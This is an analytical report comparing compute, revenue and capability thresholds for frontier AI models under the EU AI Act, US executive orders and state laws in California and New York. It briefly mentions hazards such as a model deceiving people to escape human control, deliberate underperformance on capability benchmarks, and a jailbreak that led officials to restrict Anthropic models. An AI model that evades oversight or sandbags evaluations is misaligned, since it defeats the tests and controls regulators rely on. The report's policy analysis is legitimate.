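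Raising the threshold once would not work for long. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 to 20 months, so a threshold of 10^26 would soon be as far behind the frontier as 10^25 had been. They therefore propose reviews twice a year, each allowing for compute to roughly double before the next. They also considered automatically setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but developers would find this hard to plan around, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

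Other experts in the pool looked at measuring capability directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start from the observation that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The regulator would first collect many models' scores on a varied set of tests. A statistical method called principal component analysis would then find the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The weights give any new model an overall score:

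S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here b₁ to bₙ are the model's results on the individual benchmarks and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The model has high-impact capabilities if S reaches a cutoff based on a chosen reference model. Testing can stop early for a model that does poorly on individual benchmarks, which saves work. The paper's example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, covering broad knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming.

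This is much closer to the legal test than a compute count, and it would also work for a model trained with unusually little compute. But the result depends on the reference model, which the study leaves to the regulator. Its example is GPT-4o, from May 2024, which in late 2026 would bring in many models far behind the best. The study recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. It also proposes countermeasures against deliberate underperformance, since developers would have a reason to seek low scores to avoid the duties. Benchmarks cannot replace compute for early notification, because they can only test a trained model.

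Heim and Koessler defend compute partly for this reason. They consider it the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute "for now" but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk.

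Most of these proposals are compatible with the current Act. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. In an earlier question-and-answer page, the Commission also mentioned possibly adding thresholds alongside the existing one.

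### Where the category stands in late 2026

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on it since.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules to be postponed in favour of more urgent work.

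The AI Office has mostly dealt with developers in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies supplied information and discussed how to improve their risk assessments. The Commission plans to continue the dialogues and to use formal powers where they are not enough. Mätzler reports that when the office sent its first formal requests for information in August, it asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about the duties attached to that category.

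Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to be public as of early December 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission has designated a model or that a developer has successfully rebutted the presumption. A rebuttal could have succeeded without the public knowing, because the article requires the Commission to publish only the list, which would not include a model whose developer had succeeded.

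## Two US executive orders: a compute line in 2023, a classified cyber test in 2026

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. Its national categories have come from executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke at once. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, defined a category of models by their dangerous capabilities but applied it by counting computing operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, relies on a classified test of what a model can do.

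### The "dual-use foundation model"

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its training on broad data, generally using self-supervision, its size of at least tens of billions of parameters, and its usefulness in a wide range of contexts. These criteria resemble the EU's definition of a "general-purpose AI model", but the order's definition also required "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy, or to public health or safety.

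One of the order's examples of such tasks was making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others were finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and using deception to escape human control.

A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform well at these tasks. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the label by training a model to refuse dangerous requests if a little fine-tuning would undo the refusals. Under the order, safeguards supplied with a model didn't affect its classification. The European Commission later took a similar position on its own upper tier, ruling out arguments based on safeguards.

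The order required companies to report to the government if they were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from attack, who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the weights were secured. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

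A company could not easily tell from the definition whether it owed these reports. In October 2023 there was no accepted test for whether a model "substantially" helps a novice make a weapon, and the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. A company still planning a training run also had no model to test.

### The interim numbers

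The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until it did, reporting applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

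The phrase "integer or floating-point" includes the whole-number arithmetic that the EU's wording leaves out.

The cluster figure is a speed, unlike the other two. A cluster running at exactly that peak would reach the model threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, a run large enough to be reportable would take about 29 days, so the cluster threshold covered facilities that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. Such a cluster would need about 50,000 Nvidia H800s, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, based on the chip's peak speed. Whoever acquired or built one had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a large model on it. The government could therefore look for large training runs without relying entirely on developers' own compute totals, although cluster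 owners still reported on themselves.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. The order doesn't explain the difference. But models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than leading language models, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably have excluded all of them.

These numbers did not match the definition very well. A model trained only on protein sequences might have too few parameters, and too narrow a training set, to be a dual-use foundation model, but its developer would still have had to report it if training used more than 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was large and trained on broad data, but its training used only 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The interim rule would not have required Meta to report it, even if tests had shown that it could help a novice make a weapon.

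The order also used the 10^26 threshold for cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Until the department decided which models had that potential, the order presumed it of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the kind described above.

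### Why 10^26?

The order doesn't explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The most likely reason is that this was just beyond what existing models had used. Outside estimates put GPT-4, probably the largest model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore applied to the next generation of models while companies were still planning them. This fits its wording, which covered companies that merely intended to develop such a model.

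About six weeks later, EU negotiators chose 10^25, which covered GPT-4, unlike the US threshold. The tenfold gap therefore probably comes from a disagreement about whether to regulate current models or only future ones, and it is weak evidence about where danger begins. The US order attached no compute figure to any of the hazards it listed, and nothing in it suggests that a model must reach 10^26 operations before it can help make a weapon.

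The order did not last long enough for the threshold to matter much. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the largest runs would have grown from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 in 12 to 14 months, reaching the threshold around the end of 2024. The Commerce Department proposed permanent conditions in September 2024 that kept 10^26 for models, but never finalised them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

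By then the Biden administration had reused the number in an export rule issued in its last days. The rule, usually called the "AI diffusion" rule, mainly controlled advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public.

Exceeding 10^26 would have had a much more serious consequence under the export rule, which would have required a developer to get the government's permission, than under the executive order, which only required it to give the government information. An arbitrary line does less damage when crossing it only leads to paperwork. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule, saying that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic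 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same number in state law.

### The "covered frontier model"

For more than a year after the revocation, the Trump administration mostly argued against restrictions on AI models. It changed course in 2026 as models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals largely with defending government systems and critical infrastructure. Its third section creates the category "covered frontier model".

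The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model qualifies, in consultation with the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Commerce Department, through NIST.

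The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision after consulting other officials. The order is slightly ambiguous about what that decision covers, because the phrase "such a determination" follows mentions of both the general threshold and the designation of a model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the NSA decides which systems meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as saying that the director both sets the standard and applies it to each model.

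| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Working test | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Classified benchmarks and threshold |
| Who applies it | The developer | The NSA director |
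| Effect | Mandatory reports | Voluntary government access before release |

The 2026 category covers a much narrower subject than the 2023 one. A model that gave novices serious help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet a cyber threshold. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, in the sense of making models behave as people intend, to security against outside threats. For cyberattacks, though, the 2026 test measures the danger more directly than compute did. A small model trained specifically to break into computers could use far fewer than 10^26 operations in training and still exceed the cyber threshold.

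### Thirty days of access, and no licences

Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and limit who sees the model. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

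Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer that uses the whole process could wait considerably longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These models' ability to find security flaws is what makes them dangerous, but it can also help the people who have to fix those flaws.

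Under a final clause, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An agency therefore can't use the section as its legal basis for demanding a licence. The order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers agencies have under other laws. The law firm Linklaters notes that executive orders are easy to revise or repeal, so a voluntary scheme may later become mandatory.

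Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, point out that the order contains no penalty for refusing to take part. But they warn that a company that refuses could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. They advise developers to assess their own models' cyber capabilities, obtain security clearances for staff and allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

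### Limits on releases before the definition existed

The government began restricting specific models before the August deadline. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all customers.

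This was a binding order under export law, unconnected to the voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it privately that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has often done this for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of the Anthropic letter is unprecedented. The law may not apply, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, because it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

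According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

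Anthropic's comparison covers only the demonstration the company had seen, and the company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. Still, without a published threshold, outsiders could not judge whether Fable 5 was over the line and GPT-5.5 under it.

The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, The Free Press Journal reports. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also tested the filter. Anthropic also promised to report security risks and to work with the government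 on future model releases. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

If the jailbreak was the real concern, the outcome depended on safeguards. A better filter changes what users can get out of a model but leaves its underlying ability largely unchanged. Although the filter would not have affected how the model was classified under the 2023 definition, it affects whether a release is safe, so a scheme that tests only capability would need a separate way to account for it.

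The government was less coercive with OpenAI, at least formally. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

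That phrase is the closest thing to a public threshold from this period, and it is a comparison with another company's product. To apply the test to its own model, a developer would need access to Mythos 5 and some idea of which of Mythos 5's abilities worried officials.

OpenAI agreed, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations had initial access. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was limiting the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI assessed the model as below the highest cyber level in its safety policy, so its own classification did not require the restrictions the government requested.

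CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government's position was a green light, but a White House official rejected the term (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, Axios, 2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, pointing to the clause against mandatory licensing. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

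The official was right about the order, but Anthropic's experience makes it hard to regard these arrangements as purely voluntary. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to its limited release, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed that decision beforehand and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer asked to cooperate in late June knew that if it refused, the government could act quickly and on its own.

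Members of Congress noticed the lack of a general rule. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, they wrote that the action concerned a single model but appeared to be a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the rest of the industry (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

### What became public in August

At the end of July, companies were still waiting for a definition of "frontier model", which Hess (2026) listed among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini, writing after that meeting, was less sure that the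 framework was finished and called it a current draft.

The White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other developers, researchers and allied governments to guess.

Outsiders know about the definition mostly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models.

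If this account is accurate, the category has changed since June. The order mentions only cyber capabilities and doesn't limit the category to closed models. Whether a model is open or closed depends on how its developer releases it, so two models with identical hacking ability can get different labels. Exempting open models is also hard to justify on risk alone, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

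The exemption is partly practical, because the framework's controls make most sense for a model that its developer can keep private. During the 30 days, the company would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. But a developer could also do all of this with an open model before publishing the weights. Political support for open models probably also played a part. Nvidia, whose chief executive had met President Trump the week before, is a prominent advocate of open models and had staff at the meetings.

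"State-of-the-art" is relative, like the definition companies adopted in Seoul in 2024, so a model can drop out of the category without becoming less dangerous. This matters less for a review just before release, because the government sees each leading model when it is new. It would matter more if a developer a year behind released a model with the same abilities but fewer safeguards. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

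Later disclosures added very little. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies over the unpublished framework. The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly all of the substance blacked out, and they revealed almost nothing except the names of two officials involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In October the Federation of American Scientists still found no public definition of the term.

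### Is a secret capability test better than a public number?

A direct test avoids the worst problem with the 10^26 threshold, which no one has shown to be connected to any particular danger. If the NSA gives a model realistic targets and the model breaks into them, that is evidence of hacking ability. Because the NSA carries out cyber operations itself, it is also well placed to know which abilities would be new to an attacker.

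The government has not published its reasons for classifying the test, but some secrecy is easy to defend because detailed public benchmarks could help attackers. A test might use unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA does not want other governments to learn. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to fail them, or accidentally include the answers in its training data, and either would make the score meaningless.

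Outsiders cannot check the results of the classified test. If the testers give a model too few attempts or poor tools, it may score below its real ability. An academic group could rerun a public test and find the mistake, but here the NSA would have to find its own. The lack of outside checking is the Federation of American Scientists' central criticism, because the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it. Developers have no equivalent of the EU's procedure for contesting a classification, and by its own terms the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

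Developers also find it harder to plan for a capability test, even a public one, because it gives them less warning than a compute threshold. Secrecy makes planning harder still, because even excellent scores on public hacking benchmarks don't show whether a finished model is above the cutoff. The order partly solves this by letting developers ask about a model under development. A large company in regular contact with the NSA can do that fairly easily, but a start-up without cleared staff may struggle. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the arrangement favours the big companies that have read the rules. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published.

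Critics also worry about abuse. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption as well as avoidable mistakes. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and for the basis of the Anthropic restrictions. Gao also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk. If she is right, the lack of a published standard is a bigger problem than it would be under a truly voluntary arrangement.

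The arguments for secrecy apply to the test tasks much more than to the definition. The government could say that the definition covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, and attackers would learn nothing useful. The 2023 order published a very similar description. The government could also disclose how many models it has designated, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner, without revealing any test questions.

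Outsiders could check the classified test without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take more time and money, though the federation considers both manageable. Outside assessment would make errors in the benchmark easier to catch, but a developer outside the process would still not know where the threshold was.

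## "Frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois law

Three US states have enacted laws on "frontier models": California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 order. They add a revenue test, so the heavier duties apply only to developers that bring in more than $500 million a year.

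### SB 1047 and its cost test

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have regulated "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

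Because a model had to meet both conditions, the cost test could only take models out of the category. An Nvidia H800 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 35 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A model of that size would therefore have met the cost test only if the market price was above:

$100 million ÷ 35 million chip-hours ≈ $2.90 per chip-hour

At $2 an hour, the training would have cost $70 million, so the bill would not have applied. As computing got cheaper, the $100 million cost test would eventually have excluded many models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

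Under a separate test for fine-tuning, the bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Unmodified copies and most lesser modifications were "covered model derivatives", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that these did not cause serious harm either. California's compute threshold was fixed, unlike the EU's later one-third rule, so it would have equalled 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

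Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. The message is reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

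Newsom's point about small models is a good reason to add other tests, but it doesn't show that large models need no rules. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the 10^26 threshold and greatly reduced the duties of developers above it. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. The legislature concedes in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require more legislation.

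### The four definitions in SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses four labels, each of which depends on the one before. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a **foundation model** as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

California law defines a **frontier model** as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model first trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 to teach it to reason. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would not be a frontier model, because its output isn't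 general. California did not copy the Biden order's much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company therefore enters the category when training begins, before it has a model to test.

A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All of the group's revenue counts, so Google DeepMind's total includes its parent company's advertising revenue. A start-up that spends billions of investors' dollars on training but has $400 million in revenue is not large. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes large in 2028.

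The definitions are less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more. The modified model appears to be a frontier model, since the original run counts toward the total. But the company probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because that label depends on the compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

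The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to clarify that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such clause. It also doesn't specify whether developers should count synthetic data or abandoned training runs. The European Commission has issued detailed guidance on both questions.

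### Which duties go with which label

Being a foundation model brings no duties by itself. The law divides its requirements between all frontier developers and the large ones:

| Requirement in SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts when releasing a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
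| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, which a company can provide on the documentation page it probably publishes anyway. The lower tier is weaker still because the law's civil penalty, shown in the last row of the table, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no penalty to seek. Safety staff at a company of any size can sue over retaliation.

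Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because the definition covers only frontier models, the law encourages but does not require developers to report a disaster caused by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The protections for safety staff are broader and cover dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes.

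### How the definition changed in 2025

An early version of SB 53 had only one category of company. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The committee then added a $100 million revenue test to avoid burdening start-ups.

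Legislators narrowed the bill again in early September, after industry objected. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which removed companies with revenue between the old and new thresholds from the top tier. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Another amendment narrowed which models the duties cover. In the July version, a company that had trained one model above the threshold had duties for all its foundation models, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some posed no material catastrophic risk. Under the final law, the duties apply only to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. The law therefore doesn't require a risk assessment when a leading company releases a small model, even if that model is nearly as capable as the company's largest.

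Other changes made the law stricter. The threshold for deaths or injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50. Frontier developers with revenue below $100 million now have the basic duties, whereas the July amendments would have given them none.

The September amendments also made the definitions harder to update. The July bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, though not to bring in poorly funded developers or ones well behind the frontier. For those, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal. In the final law, California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can make them. (The department's review was the subject of public debate in November 2026.)

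The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the department can recommend capability criteria as well as new numerical thresholds. But under the law, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Capability tests do badly on early notice and simplicity, which is a reason to keep some kind of compute threshold, even though training compute is hard for outsiders to verify.

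The business groups also objected to the revenue test. In their letter to the committee, they argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a highly capable model. They cited the governor's own expert report, which had warned against general tests of company size. Large companies have an obvious interest in seeing smaller competitors regulated too, but the argument is sound to the extent that low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer.

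SB 53 avoids the other concern raised in the report, about large companies in other industries, because its revenue test applies only to frontier developers. Anthropic supported exempting smaller companies, writing that they are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

### Making a company's own thresholds enforceable

SB 53 leaves it to large frontier developers to set capability thresholds. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe the company's safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

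The developer must then comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. Suppose a company promises to strengthen its protection against theft once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If its tests show that a new model can do this and the company releases it without the extra protection, the company has broken California law, even though the legislature chose neither that threshold nor that safeguard. Critics accused OpenAI of breaching the duty to comply with its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

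Under SB 53, compute and revenue determine which companies need a framework, and each company's own capability thresholds then determine what it must do about each model. The state avoids writing capability tests for a fast-moving technology, but two companies with equally dangerous models can have different legal obligations because one promised more in its framework.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise threshold with a specific safeguard is easier to enforce than a commitment to take "appropriate" measures. A company can also weaken its framework without the state's approval, as long as it reviews the document every year and publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is only 0.2 percent of revenue even for a company that barely qualifies as large.

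Anthropic argued in its letter that the law would still help because it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already follow, and because competition could otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Both arguments are stronger for companies that already had detailed frameworks when the law took effect, because those companies would have to weaken their frameworks in public.

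### New York and distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the National Law Review, that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, much as SB 1047 did. A model also qualified if its developer distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

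The distillation test covered small models that are unusually capable for their training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, suggests that legislators added the test because they were concerned about DeepSeek's R1 model.

But the test would probably not have covered a small company that cheaply copied a leading model. The act applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If a start-up had spent $6 million distilling a frontier model, the result would also have been a frontier model, but the start-up would have had no duties because its spending was far below the threshold. The test mattered mainly for companies that had already trained large models and were releasing smaller versions of them.

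Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article, including its cost tests and distillation test, and adopts California's definitions almost word for word.

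CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped the distillation test because developers might find other ways to make small but powerful models, which the test would have missed. That is a reason to broaden the test, but removing it left a larger gap, because a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. That total would not normally include the training of the model it was distilled from, since the distilled model is usually a separate model and not a modification of the original.

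According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for developing models over the previous 12 months. This would cover a relatively cheap model from a company with a large research budget, however it was made, but would still miss a company that spends little in total. Massachusetts is considering a bill that uses California's tests.

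New York's amended act differs from California's mainly in how the state administers it. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. In both states the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version passed in June 2025.

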